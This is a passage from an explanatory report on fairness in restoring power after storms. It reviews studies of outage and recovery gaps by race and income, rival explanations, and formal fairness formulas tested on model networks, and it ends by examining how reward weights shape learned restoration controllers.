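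The clearest gap was in who lost power. Each ten-point rise in a tract's percentile for minority status and limited English was associated with a 3.5 percentage point higher chance of an outage. Adjusting for tree cover and paved surfaces reduced the difference to 0.7 points. *Climate change impacts on tropical cyclone–induced power outage risk* (Guikema, 2025) used simulated storms and a model trained on past outages, and also found higher outage risks for Hispanic, non-white and low-income populations.

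Gaps in recovery were much smaller. A ten-point rise on the housing and transport theme, which covers mobile homes, crowding and households without a car, lowered recovery by 0.42 percentage points. The average tract had recovered 77% of its lost light, and even a 50-point rise on this theme would lower recovery by only about two points. Higher scores on the socioeconomic theme were also linked to lower recovery, though slightly less strongly. For minority status, the overall estimate was too uncertain to show a gap. When Lim and colleagues compared tracts within the same county and storm, that estimate became smaller but statistically clear, at 0.28 points.

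Lim and colleagues conclude that disparities begin before restoration does. They may be right, but under their method a neighbourhood that crews reconnected within a day would look as if it had never lost power, so some of the measured gap in who lost power could be a gap in who got it back quickly. The restoration order also controls whether a tract recovers on day 5 or day 25, but the day-30 measure counts both the same.

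*High-resolution analysis of power outages and extreme weather events exposes environmental injustice* (An and Kim, 2025) gives stronger evidence of a racial gap in restoration. It uses 18 months of daily outage data by ZIP code from California, Texas and Georgia, covering many kinds of extreme weather. Black, Hispanic and low-income communities had more severe outages than white and high-income ones of similar density, and restoration was slower in minority communities. The researchers found little evidence that historical disinvestment or greater exposure to hazards explained the gap.

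In New York City, outages caused by rain or snow between 2017 and 2020 lasted an average of 12.4 hours in the most vulnerable neighbourhoods and 7.7 hours in the least vulnerable, according to earlier research cited in *Optimized Renewable Energy Planning MDP for Socially-Equitable Electricity Coverage in the US* (Kinnarkar and Arief, 2025). These averages don't show whether the damage was similar. *Electricity inaccessibility across historically redlined and present-day disadvantaged areas* examines the city's old mortgage-risk maps, which graded neighbourhoods from A to D. Areas once graded A had fewer interruptions and outage calls in 2017–2019. Repairing the other areas sooner would not remove this difference in how often the power fails.

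### Null and contrary findings

Sabari, Ibrar and Salman (2026), in *Post-Hurricane Power Outage Recovery*, extended the county approach to 21 hurricanes in 27 states and found no consistent link between recovery time and either social vulnerability or the number of critical facilities. This conflicts less with the earlier county study than it appears to, because Sabari and colleagues built their own vulnerability index around health, preparedness and evacuation. When they looked at median income separately, higher-income counties recovered faster, although the strength of the link varied with outage severity. Counties with more economic output per person recovered more slowly. The data have visible errors, with some counties reporting outages for more than 100% of their customers.

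North Carolina may be an exception. *Power Outages and Social Vulnerability* (Kagiliery, 2026), a master's project, combined outage records with environmental and census data for the state's tracts. It found that race and income were linked to shorter average outages, largely contrary to earlier findings. *Who Gets Left in the Dark?* (2026) used Duke Energy's outage data for the state from May 2024 to January 2026 and found that outage risk did not always match socioeconomic vulnerability. In the study by Ganz and colleagues, Isaias is the only storm with a negative estimate and the only one for which the data cover just North Carolina. That estimate is very uncertain, but together these results are a reason not to assume the same gap exists everywhere.

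### Rival explanations

Every study has trouble measuring damage. Suppose two counties each have 6,000 customers without power and four repair crews. In one, three feeders serving 2,000 customers each have failed, and each takes one crew four hours to repair. In the other, 120 tap lines serving 50 customers each are down, and each takes one crew two hours. Ignoring travel time, the first county has all its power back in four hours and the second in 60. A model that measures the storm's impact by the peak number of customers without power would treat the two counties as equally hard hit.

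The path of the storm can also create a gap in outage length. After Hurricane Ida, the inland ZIP codes with the longest outages were in the east of the affected area and those with no outages were in the west, according to *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards* (2022). If poorer communities were mostly in the east, they would have had longer outages whatever order the crews followed.

Writing in The Conversation, Ganz and Ji suggest that vulnerable communities may also wait longer because they tend to live in older neighbourhoods whose equipment needs more repair, or farther from the critical facilities that utilities restore first. Old equipment can take longer to repair, and a rule that ranks repairs by customers restored per hour would also give those repairs lower priority.

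Guikema notes that power takes longer to restore in areas served by rural utilities. In Puerto Rico, debris blocked narrow roads, landslides hit the mountainous interior, and the most remote communities were among the last to get power back. Repairs in sparsely populated areas also rank lower. A statistical link between rural poverty and long outages could therefore reflect distance, road access or the rule used to order repairs.

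A home's position on the feeder also affects how long it waits for power. If a storm breaks a feeder in three places and each repair takes two hours, one crew working outward from the substation reconnects the nearest customers after two hours and the farthest after six, which is the soonest it could reconnect them. Lim and colleagues say they could not observe how local networks were laid out, and outage counts by county or ZIP code don't include this information either.

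A high-priority area can still wait a long time for power for physical reasons. Officials in Puerto Rico made the San Juan area a priority, but the storm had damaged a large power station nearby, and most of the remaining generation was in the south. The capital therefore had to wait for repairs to long transmission lines, and its district lost more than 110 days of electricity.

Researchers can adjust for some of these factors, but whether they should depends on what they want to find out. They should adjust for density to test whether dispatchers favour richer neighbourhoods over equally dense poor ones, but not to test whether a most-customers-first rule makes poor people wait longer, because low density is one reason the rule puts them last. Even if adjusting for density removes the gap, the rule may still have caused it.

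### How county averages can mislead

County averages can hide differences between neighbourhoods or make them appear where none exist. Four invented counties have equal populations.

| County | Share of residents who are poor | Poor residents' wait | Other residents' wait | County average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30 hours | 10 hours | 26 hours |
| B | 20% | 50 hours | 30 hours | 34 hours |
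| C | 80% | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| D | 20% | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |

In both county A and county B, poor residents wait 20 hours longer than their neighbours. But the average wait is shorter in A, the poorer county, so comparing the county averages would suggest that poverty is associated with faster restoration.

In counties C and D, everyone in the same county waits equally long, but across the two counties poor people wait longer on average, at 36 hours against 24. Changing the restoration order within each county would not close that gap. County C might need more crews, stronger lines or mutual aid from other utilities.

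### Separating the rule from the damage

Most researchers work from outage counts or satellite images. These show roughly when power returned, but not when a crew arrived, what it found or which other jobs were waiting. According to Román and colleagues, Puerto Rico's utility tracked outages in detail but shared only totals with the public and government agencies.

A dispatch log would let researchers split each wait into parts. In this invented example, two streets lose power in the same storm.

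| Part of the wait | Street P | Street Q |
|---|---|---|
| Before the utility knows of the damage | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| In the queue for a crew | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Crew travel | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Repair | 11 hours | 7 hours |
| Total | 30 hours | 22 hours |

Street P waits eight hours longer, even though both jobs spent the same time in the queue. Better fault detection and newer equipment would help Street P more than a higher priority weight.

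To study the queue itself, researchers would need to know when the utility learned of each fault, how many customers it affected, whether it served a critical facility, and when a crew received the job. They would also need the damage assessment, including estimated repair time, and a record of when the upstream lines were live and the roads open. They could then compare similar jobs from the same utility and storm that were ready for repair on the same day, affected similar numbers of customers, and had similar repair times. If the jobs in poorer areas still spent longer in the queue, someone was departing from the published rule or using information missing from the records.

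Large storms produce enough repair jobs for this kind of matching. After Helene, Duke Energy's crews had to repair more than 60,000 locations in the Carolinas, according to Charlotte Magazine's *One Year Post-Helene, A Look At Duke Energy’s Response*.

Even if similar repairs wait equally long in every area, the rule itself could still make poor areas wait longer. If jobs there usually reconnect fewer customers per hour, dispatchers could apply the rule perfectly and still leave those areas until last. Researchers could measure this effect by replaying the same list of jobs under another rule and comparing the waits, much as Eversource's engineers replayed the inspections of a real storm. They could also test it when a utility changes its rule, particularly if a neighbouring utility keeps the old one through the same storms.

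### Intent, neutral rules and harm

Some unequal waits could be intentional. Ganz and colleagues cite research by Tormos-Aponte, García-López and Painter (2021) on clientelism in restoring power after disasters, where public services are exchanged for political support. Satellite images alone might not reveal this, because favoured towns might also be dense ones, and density could seem to explain their shorter waits. Román and colleagues compared waiting times with income, age, housing density and remoteness, but not with votes, so their results can't rule out political favouritism. Stronger evidence would be instructions to crews that showed favouritism, or waits for similar repairs that varied with party support.

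A neutral rule can also produce unequal treatment that nobody intended, and this explanation best fits the evidence from Puerto Rico. Ganz and colleagues describe the usual way of restoring power as procedurally fair but say it takes no account of residents' vulnerability. Housing density and wiring hardly change between storms, so the same neighbourhoods may be reconnected last each time. This could happen even if, as a utility could reasonably point out, many of the people it reconnects first are poor.

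An outage of the same length can harm some residents more than others. In the hurricanes that Lim and colleagues studied, outages in areas with large minority populations were 4.6 percentage points more likely to coincide with temperatures of at least 90°F (32°C) than outages elsewhere in the same state during the same storm. A year after Beryl, about one in eight people in a Houston-area survey said they had still not recovered, and lower-income households had the most lasting disruption, according to Axios' *One year after Beryl, recovery divides Houston by income* (2025). The survey covers all the storm's effects, so it can't show how much of this came from the outage.

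*Grid development for energy justice and a just transition* reports that about 14.5 million American households rely on electrically powered medical equipment, and that nearly a third of them had an outage within a 12-month period. In the county study, the average outage lasted nearly two days if the extra 170 minutes was about 6.1% of it. Without those minutes, the wait would still be far longer than many home batteries last.

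## What would a fairer order look like, and what would it cost?

Changing the most-customers-first rule means deciding what would be fairer, and people who care about fairness disagree about that. Engineers have turned several moral principles into formulas and tested them on model networks. In some of these tests a fairer order has a large downside, and in others it has none.

### Five principles and their formulas

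In the table, y is the share of an area's electricity demand met during the recovery, n is the number of areas, and s is a score for how vulnerable an area's residents are.

| Principle | Formula |
|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | Make the sum of all the y values as large as possible |
| Priority to the worst off | Make the smallest y as large as possible (max-min) |
| Equality | Make the Jain index as large as possible, or the Gini index as small as possible |
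| Equal chances | Give each area the same probability of going first, or the same number of turns |
| Greater claims of need | Make the largest s × (1 − y) as small as possible |

The two equality indices are:

- Jain index = (sum of y)² ÷ (n × sum of y²)
- Gini index = sum of the differences between every pair of areas ÷ ((n − 1) × sum of y)

If every area receives the same share, the Jain index is 1 and the Gini index is 0. If one area receives everything, the Jain index falls to 1/n and the Gini index rises to 1.

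Max-min and equality are forms of horizontal fairness, which aims at comparable service everywhere. Weighting by need is vertical fairness, which favours places where an outage does more harm. In *Fairly Extreme*, Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023) connect max-min with the philosopher John Rawls's argument that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so his argument doesn't automatically extend to a repair queue.

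### The alpha-fair family

A planner doesn't have to choose between the greatest total and the worst-off area. The alpha-fair formulas cover both and everything in between. They give each area a value that depends on its service, then add up the values:

value = y^(1 − α) ÷ (1 − α), or log y if α = 1

When α is zero, the value is y, so the formula maximises total service. As α rises, extra service counts for more in places that have little. A small improvement is worth 1 ÷ y^α, so at α = 2 it counts four times as much in an area with half the service. As α grows without limit, only the worst-served area matters, which is the max-min rule.

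In an invented example, two areas called Valley and Hill have equal demand. Crews have just enough time to give Valley service for the full day if they ignore Hill. Fallen trees block the road to Hill, so each hour of service there takes four times as much crew time. If v and h are the shares of the day that Valley and Hill have service, the limit on crew time is v + 4h = 1, and the best split satisfies v ÷ h = 4^(1/α).

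| α | Valley | Hill | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| No limit (max-min) | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The price of fairness is the share of total service that the two areas lose relative to the most efficient plan. At α = 1, which engineers call proportional fairness, the crews divide their time equally. Moving from α = 2 to max-min takes about 13 percentage points from Valley and gives about 3 to Hill. Whether that is a good trade is a value judgment.

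### Levelling down

Now suppose that a collapsed bridge prevents Hill from getting more than 10% of its demand, whatever the crews do. They can give Hill its 10% and still have time to give Valley 60%. The Jain index of this plan is 0.66. The crews could raise it to 1, the maximum, by giving Valley only 10% as well and leaving half their time unused. This would make Valley much worse off without helping anyone in Hill.

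Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. People who believe in priority for the worse off can avoid it, because they care about how badly off each area is, not the size of the gap. To them, extra service for Valley is always worth something, but extra service for Hill is worth more. Every alpha-fair formula with a finite α works this way and would score the plan with the idle crews lower. Max-min alone scores the two plans equally because Hill gets 10% in both, so choosing between them requires a second step.

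Someone who values equality can reply that it is one value among several, and that few people would sacrifice everything else for it. A visible gap can also cause harm, for instance if people without power see lights across the road and stop trusting the utility. These are good reasons to measure inequality after a storm, but they only weakly support having a program minimise inequality alone.

Other equality measures face the same objection. *Equitable Power Grid Restoration Considering Decision Maker's Risk Tolerance*, by Sabzi, Lim and colleagues, uses Theil's T index, which can separate inequality between sections of a grid from inequality within them. They prefer it to rules based only on the extremes, which outliers can distort. Within each section, however, they minimise the gap between the largest and smallest cuts, partly because this makes the problem easier to solve.

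### Lotteries and turns

A lottery gives people the same chance instead of the same result. If one crew has to repair two identical streets, one street must wait longer, and choosing the order by coin toss doesn't increase SAIDI. If the repairs are unequal, a lottery gives a higher SAIDI on average than the best order. In the earlier example of a broken feeder and tap line, SAIDI was 13.2 minutes with the feeder first and 24.6 minutes with the tap line first. A fair coin would give an average of 18.9 minutes. If the tap line had a one-in-ten chance of going first, the average would be 14.3 minutes, about 9% above the minimum.

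During load shedding, utilities already rotate outages so that people take turns losing power. After storms, the turns would have to be spread over years, perhaps by giving some priority to streets that waited longest last time. Neither taking turns nor tossing a coin accounts for need. A coin toss gives a street with a ventilator user the same chance of early restoration as a street of holiday homes, so these methods are best for choosing between places with similar claims.

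### Six broken lines and ten crew members

*Restoring Power Fairly*, published in November 2026, tests several of these principles on the same storm damage. Its model is a standard test network with 33 connection points, 32 of which serve customers. Six lines are broken, and each takes 20 to 50 crew-hours to repair. Ten crew members start at 8 a.m., and the plan covers 24 hours. The breaks divide the network into seven areas. One still has grid power, three have some local generation, and three have no power.

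Under the lowest-cost plan, the dark area with the least demand has no power for 17 hours. The max-min plan repairs that area's line third and reconnects it after ten hours. No plan could make the longest wait shorter. The repairs that reach the three dark areas need 35, 20 and 40 crew-hours, so ten people take nine and a half hours to finish them, which becomes ten because the model works in whole hours.

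Sharing out power differently could not have achieved this, because an area that is cut off for 17 hours can't receive more than 7/24 of its daily demand. But the change causes deeper cuts for some customers in an area with more demand between 5 p.m. and 11 p.m., when solar output is low.

The next table compares the main plans. The second-to-last column is derived from the study's figures for how far each plan falls short of max-min.

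| Plan | Increase in cost | Price of fairness | Service at the worst-served place | Jain index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | none | none | 29% | 0.933 |
| Fairer plan with a cap on cost | 8.6% | 1.0% | 42% | 0.956 |
| α from 0.25 to 1 | 54.0% | 6.0% | 38% | 0.970 |
| α = 2 | 87.7% | 9.7% | 58% | 0.975 |
| α = 5 | 75.0% | 8.3% | 58% | 0.981 |
| Max-min | 52.4% | 5.8% | 58% | 0.967 |

### Why the same plan costs 5.8% or 52.4%

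The max-min plan raises the cost by 52.4%, but its price of fairness is only 5.8%. The price of fairness is the fall in energy served, divided by the large amount that the lowest-cost plan serves. The cost formula charges $73 for each megawatt-hour supplied and $2,000 for each one not supplied, so it mainly reflects unserved energy, which starts from a small amount. The published costs and percentages imply roughly these quantities:

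| | Lowest cost | Max-min | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy served | 69.2 MWh | 65.2 MWh | −5.8% |
| Energy not served | 4.8 MWh | 8.8 MWh | +83% |
| Cost | $14,710 | $22,410 | +52.4% |

All three percentages are correct. A supporter of the plan could quote 5.8% and an opponent 83%, so readers need to know what such a figure is a percentage of.

The extra $7,700 is an estimate of customers' losses, not a bill that the utility pays. The crew is the same size in both plans, and the utility supplies slightly less electricity under max-min. The estimate uses one value of lost load for every customer and every hour. If the sixteenth hour without power does more harm than the second, as deprivation cost assumes, the true extra cost is smaller than $7,700 and might be negative.

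### A cheaper plan that closes part of the gap

The researchers also capped the cost increase at 25%, 40% or 50%. They tried each cap with α at 1, 2 and 10, and every combination led to the same outcome, which cost 8.6% more than the minimum. The worst-served place gets 42% of its demand, up from 29% under the lowest-cost plan, which closes three-sevenths of the gap between that plan and the max-min plan.

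That improvement equals three more hours of full service and costs about $420 per hour. Going to max-min adds four more hours, at about $1,600 each. A planner who stopped at the 8.6% plan would therefore be implicitly valuing an hour of full service at somewhere between about $420 and $1,600.

Raising the cap from 25% to 50% made no difference, and the max-min plan required 52.4%, just above the higher cap. Drawbacks and benefits change in jumps because a half-repaired line carries no power. A regulator who set a cap without seeing the alternative plans could easily set it too low to make any difference, or higher than the best available plan needs.

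### When stronger fairness costs less

Max-min puts the most emphasis on the worst-served place, but it has a lower price of fairness than any other uncapped plan in the table. One reason is that the fairness formulas use the share of demand that each place receives, so a place that uses little electricity counts as much as one that uses a lot. The price of fairness is calculated from megawatt-hours instead. When the researchers gave all 32 places the same demand, the price of fairness no longer fell as α rose, and it levelled off at 14.2%.

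Max-min also leaves the program more freedom than α = 2 does. Once the worst-served place has as much service as possible, the program can choose the cheapest plan for the other places. At α = 2, it also has to keep balancing service among them.

How fair a plan looks depends on the measure. The plans with α at 1 or below have a higher Jain index than the 8.6% plan, but they cost 54% more than the minimum and give the worst-served place less of its demand, only 38%. Even the lowest-cost plan has a Jain index of 0.933, despite the 17-hour blackout, because most places have nearly full service. A utility that published only this index could make a very unequal recovery look almost perfectly equal.

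### Adding vulnerability

To test vertical fairness, the researchers gave each place a vulnerability score from 1 to 5, then minimised the largest product of a place's score and its unmet demand. They drew the scores at random, so the results show how the formula behaves but not what it would do for real vulnerable communities.

The researchers also set a floor that guaranteed each place at least a certain fraction of the service it would get under the α = 2 plan. With the floor at 75%, the new plan achieved the best possible result for both the worst-served place and the largest weighted shortfall. It cost 76.5% more than the minimum, compared with 87.7% more for the α = 2 plan.

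Some of the gain came without changing the repairs. During the evening shortage, the program could keep a place with a score of 5 fully supplied by cutting supply more deeply at two places with a score of 1 in the same area. This is cheaper than sending crews elsewhere, but it works only among places that already have a live connection.

Removing the floor saved only about $30, but service at the worst-served place fell from 58% to 37%, because nothing else in the program protected that place once its weighted shortfall was small enough. Under cost caps of up to 50%, however, the plans with a 75% floor had the same largest weighted shortfall as the plans that ignored vulnerability. Without the floor, raising the cap from 25% to 50% reduced that shortfall from 65 to 45.

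*Restoring Power Fairly* also shows when the two kinds of fairness must conflict. Suppose two areas with vulnerability scores of 2 and 1 have equal demand, and there is only enough power for one of them. Max-min gives each area half the power. The need formula gives two-thirds to the more vulnerable area and one-third to the other. But if a damaged line limits the more vulnerable area to 40%, the best plan under both formulas is 40% for that area and 60% for the other. Fixing the line allows a better result under each formula, but the two formulas then lead to different plans again.

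Local generators can raise such limits before a storm arrives. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience-Oriented DG Siting and Sizing Considering Energy Equity Constraint*, choose where to build them while capping the share of demand that each community can expect to lose. The cap is closer to ensuring that everyone has enough than to equality, because communities' losses may differ as long as none exceeds its cap.

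### Even cuts across 9,765 damage patterns

Sundar and colleagues used a smaller network, with 14 connection points and ten loads, but tested far more damage scenarios. In each of 9,765 scenarios, they removed five lines and looked for the plan that would cut the least load.

They first doubled the priority weight of two loads. The two loads' average share of the cuts fell from about 16% to 10%, but the average Gini index barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.85. The new weights moved outages to other customers without spreading them more evenly. Giving some customers a higher weight therefore doesn't necessarily make a utility's service more equal.

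They then added a constraint with a setting called ε, which runs from 0 for no requirement to 1 for identical cuts. If d is the load cut at each point, every plan must satisfy:

(1 − ε + ε√n) × √(sum of d²) ≤ sum of d

At ε = 0.5, every case had a plan that met the requirement, but the total cut rose by as much as 142%. At ε = 0.9, the largest rise was 402%, and no plan met the requirement in 1,715 cases. The constraint also worked alongside priority weights. At ε = 0.8, doubling the weights reduced the two loads' share of the cuts from 17% to about 5%.

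These percentages are much higher than 5.8%, but they aren't directly comparable with it because Sundar and colleagues define the price of fairness as the rise in load cut. By a similar calculation, the price of fairness for the max-min plan on the 33-point network would be 83%. Sundar and colleagues also equalise the megawatts lost rather than the share of demand lost, so a town and a village that each lose 3 MW count as equal, even if 3 MW is all that the village uses.

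The 14-point network also supports the finding that stronger fairness can cost less. Sundar and colleagues tested formulas that put increasing emphasis on the largest cuts. In 5,166 of the 9,765 cases, the cost did not rise steadily with that emphasis.

*Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that limiting inequality with a Gini coefficient for the grid may increase total cuts only marginally. Findings can differ because the increase depends on how strict the limit is and whether the remaining lines can carry power to the places that need it.

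### Fairer plans with little or no loss

A fairer order reduces the total service restored least when a utility can move the scarce resource without wasting it. In a doctoral thesis at the Colorado School of Mines, *An Equity-Centered Methodology to Mitigate the Consequences of Long-Duration Power Outages*, Dugan (2024) models vehicle-mounted batteries sent to neighbourhoods after a disaster. Giving priority to vulnerable customers changed who received energy but did not reduce the total restored, probably because a battery can deliver the same amount wherever it is parked, as long as the customers there can use all of it. An hour of a repair crew's work, by contrast, can reconnect thousands of people in one place and a handful in another.

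*Multi-agent Modeling of Hazard-Household-Infrastructure Nexus for Equitable Resilience Assessment* (Esmalian, Wang and Mostafavi, 2021) simulated repairs in Harris County, Texas. The researchers built an artificial power network and a sample of 2,500 households that matched census data. They used surveys taken after three hurricanes to estimate how long different households can tolerate an outage. In the model, a household suffers hardship once its outage lasts longer than it can tolerate.

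The simulation compared three repair orders. The baseline repaired substations and transmission lines first, then local lines in random order. One alternative prioritized areas with more people, and the other prioritized areas with higher scores on the Social Vulnerability Index. With the baseline, the share of households in hardship peaked at about 54%. Both alternatives lowered the peak to about 47%.

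| Repair order | Change in hardship, racial minority households | Change in hardship, white households |
|---|---|---|
| Most people first | −2% | −4% |
| Most vulnerable areas first | −8% | +4% |

Prioritizing repairs by vulnerability therefore lowered the peak as much as prioritizing them by population, but different people benefited. The improvement from 54% to 47% is less impressive than it looks, because the baseline repairs local lines in random order, which few utilities would do. The results also varied with the hurricane's category. Neither alternative helped much in category 1, the population order did best in category 3, and the vulnerability order was slightly ahead in category 4.

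Fairer plans can also improve total service if the usual plan is inefficient. *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (July 2026) divides a service area among five crews. The simplest method assigns each fault to the nearest depot, which can overload one crew while another has little to do. The new method gives each zone an adjustable number that expands or shrinks it, and changes these numbers until every crew has the same expected workload, including faults that have not happened yet.

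The number of faults per zone ranged from 58 to 116 when zones were based on the nearest depot, and from 86 to 95 with the new zones. The longest wait fell only slightly, from 4.55 to 4.43 hours, while the shortest rose from 3.99 to 4.19 hours. Unserved load after 30 days fell from about 12% to about 2%. The small change in waiting times doesn't explain that drop, so it would be unwise to expect the same gain elsewhere. The method equalises work between crews and takes no account of how vulnerable the residents are.

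### What small networks can't show

These experiments can show that a conflict between two aims is avoidable in at least one case, or explain why it arises. They can't show how much efficiency a real utility would give up for fairness. *Restoring Power Fairly* models six broken lines and one pattern of damage, while Duke Energy had more than 60,000 locations to repair after Helene. A larger network may offer more alternatives that sacrifice little efficiency, like the 8.6% plan. It may also have remote areas that are much harder to reach than any in the model.

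The model also assumes that all damage and repair needs are known at the start, that crews need no time to travel between jobs, and that the transmission grid supplies plenty of power. It uses simplified equations for power flow. After a real storm, a plan that depends on the exact timing of the third repair could lose much of its advantage if the first takes twice as long as expected.

Random vulnerability scores also leave out any link between vulnerability and repair time. In Puerto Rico, for example, the wiring in poorer neighbourhoods probably made them slower to reconnect. If vulnerable areas are usually slower to repair, putting them first will delay other customers more than a model with random scores predicts. A utility could get a better estimate by simulating its own past storms with a fairer rule.

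### Area, household or person

Every formula also needs a unit to count, such as households or people, and the choice of unit can change the order. Suppose an apartment block has 50 residents who all live alone, and a row of 30 houses has five people in each. The apartment block comes first if the formula counts households (50 to 30), but the houses come first if it counts people (150 to 50).

Most of the network models count areas or connection points. If a planner splits one area into two on the map, its residents count twice in a sum of shares, although nothing has changed on the ground. Max-min avoids this problem but doesn't account for how many people are affected. It would reduce service for 5,000 people to make a small improvement for 50, as long as the 50 were worse off.

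An area's average also doesn't show who has power and when. Half service could mean that every home has power half the time, or that half the homes have it all the time. *Restoring Power Fairly* proves that if two plans give every place the same total service, they score the same on all its fairness measures, whatever the timing. Twelve one-hour cuts therefore count the same as one 12-hour cut, even for someone who relies on a device with a four-hour battery.

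### Vulnerability scores as weights

The Social Vulnerability Index is a practical source of weights because it is public, covers the whole United States, and reveals nothing about any individual's health. But it ranks areas, and a formula that multiplies by a score requires a measure of how much more harm an outage does in one area than in another, which a ranking doesn't provide.

Suppose two areas have equal demand, there is only enough power to supply one of them in full, and the planner minimises the largest weighted shortfall. If the weights are vulnerability scores of 5 and 1, the more vulnerable area gets 83% of its demand and the other gets 17%. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the ranking unchanged, but the split becomes 58% and 42%. The ranking doesn't determine which split is right, so whoever converts it into weights is making a moral choice.

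Area scores also miss many of the people they are meant to help. In a hypothetical city, a fifth of residents live in high-vulnerability areas, where 30% of people are poor, compared with 10% elsewhere. Poor people in the high-vulnerability areas make up 6% of the city's population, and poor people elsewhere make up 8%. A rule that favours the high-vulnerability areas would therefore miss 57% of poor residents, and 70% of the people it favoured would not be poor.

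A score designed for outages can solve some of these problems. Dugan built one that combines risk to health, lack of preparation and difficulty in evacuating. Unlike a general disaster index, it includes the share of people who depend on electrical medical equipment. But those figures cover only people on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, and are available only by ZIP code. Dugan gave every census tract in a ZIP code the same figure, so the score can't show which of those tracts has more device users.

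The evacuation part shows why a planner should check what a score measures before using it as a weight. It treats people as most vulnerable if they want to leave but can't. Since fear of looting and work commitments make people less likely to leave, a higher crime rate or more residents in service jobs lowers an area's score. That may make sense for planning evacuation buses. In a restoration formula, the same score would give less weight to people who stay home without power because they have to work.

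Area scores work better for decisions that affect a whole area, such as where to send a mobile battery or which supermarket to reconnect first. They are a poor way to find a person on a ventilator, who may live in a wealthy area with a low score.

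## What changes when AI learns or proposes the order?

In most of the programs described so far, an engineer writes the ranking rule and the software applies it. Some newer programs learn a rule through trial and error on simulated outages. Others use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to propose the next repair. Someone still has to decide how much each customer's power matters, but that decision can be harder to find.

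### What utilities use now

Utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*. Results that are uneven or can't be audited are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done or why. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists similar projects, including one on forecasting by Google and Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility. New York's regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure in the growing use of AI, Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*.

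Maintenance rankings can affect who loses power in the next storm, but they don't set the restoration order. Utilities set that order with software such as automatic switching and Eversource's crew program, which follow steps and scoring formulas that engineers wrote. The learned and language-model systems described below are research projects that their developers tested in simulation. Some utilities may be running trials they haven't made public.

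### How a program learns what to restore

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step, the program receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action. It then gets a score, called the reward. Over many simulated runs, training adjusts the program to collect more reward. Engineers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy.

*Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* applies this method to a small test network that a disaster has cut off from the main grid. The network has 15 critical loads and four local sources of power: a battery, solar panels, a wind turbine and a small fuel-burning generator. The controller makes a decision every five minutes for six hours.

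- **State:** the wind and solar forecasts, the power each load received in the last step, the battery's charge, the remaining fuel and the time.
- **Action:** how much power to give each load, and how much to draw from the battery and the generator.
- **Reward:** a score for the load served, minus penalties.

The policy is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers. In each round of training, the computer makes slightly altered copies of the policy and runs each in a grid simulator. It then shifts the original towards the alterations that earned more reward. The researchers created 60 restoration tasks with different patterns of demand, trained the policy on 32 of them and tested it on others.

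In 15 test scenarios, loads were without power for an average of 135 minutes under the learned policy and 185 minutes under an optimiser that recalculated its plan at every step. In one scenario the researchers examined closely, the optimiser restored many loads while the wind was strong and had to drop some of them when the wind weakened. The learned policy stored more of the early energy in the battery.

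This advantage depended on how wrong the forecasts were. With perfect forecasts, the optimiser earned a reward of 19.98, compared with 18.95 for the best version of a simpler learned policy. With 25% forecast errors, the optimiser earned 12.86 and the simpler policy earned up to 16.70. Learning helped the controller cope with uncertain supply, but it wasn't used to decide which loads mattered most.

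### The reward, term by term

The researchers settled that question when they wrote the reward:

reward = weighted load served − μ × weighted load dropped − voltage penalty

The first term multiplies each load's power by its priority weight. The 15 weights run from 1.0 for the two most important loads down to 0.2 for the least important. One kilowatt delivered to either of the top two loads therefore counts as much as five delivered to the bottom one. The paper says the weights reflect how critical each load is, but it identifies the loads only by their position on the network. A reader can't tell whether a given load is a hospital, or why one load is weighted 0.85 and the next 0.8.

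*Curriculum-based Reinforcement Learning for Distribution System Critical Load Restoration* (2022) uses the same 15 weights in the same order, and the same voltage penalty. Reusing them is sensible because researchers can compare algorithms only if the test stays the same. The danger is that a utility might adopt the software without changing the example weights.

The second term penalises dropping a load that already has power. Here μ works like a minimum length of service, measured in five-minute steps. Suppose μ is 12. Serving a load for nine steps adds nine times its weighted power to the score, and then dropping it subtracts 12 times its weighted power. So restoring a load for less than an hour scores worse than never restoring it. The priority weight cancels out of this comparison, so the one-hour threshold is the same for a clinic and a car wash. Forty-five minutes of power could be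 very valuable to someone who needs to recharge a ventilator battery, but it would score as a net loss under this reward.

The third term penalizes voltage outside 95% to 105% of its normal level. The penalty is 100 million times the square of the deviation beyond that range, expressed as a fraction of normal. A voltage one percentage point outside the range at a single place subtracts 10,000 points per step. If load is in kilowatts, that is more than the controller could earn by serving every load on the network. But a deviation of a tenth of a percentage point subtracts only 100 points, less than the 160 points for serving a 160 kW load with the highest weight. The controller can therefore gain points by letting voltage go slightly outside the range when that lets it serve such a load.

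Other systems use different units for priority. *Towards Microgrid Resilience Enhancement via Mobile Power Sources and Repair Crews* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives each load a cost in pounds per kilowatt-hour not supplied and distinguishes essential loads, such as medical facilities, from the rest. A figure in pounds is easier to compare with a published value of lost load than a unitless 0.85.

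Published results may leave out priorities even when the reward includes them. Dolatyabi, Farajzadeh Bavil and Khodayar (2025), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration*, trained a group of controllers with priority weights from 1 to 10 and placed the critical loads at random, but measured success in unweighted kilowatts restored. On the larger of two test networks, the controllers restored about 2,309 kW, or 96% of what the local generators could supply. Total demand was 25 MW, so about 91% of it remained without power. The choice of whom to serve was especially important with so little power available, but a total in kilowatts doesn't show whether the high-priority loads were among the 9% served.

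### What Tallahassee's repair requests measured

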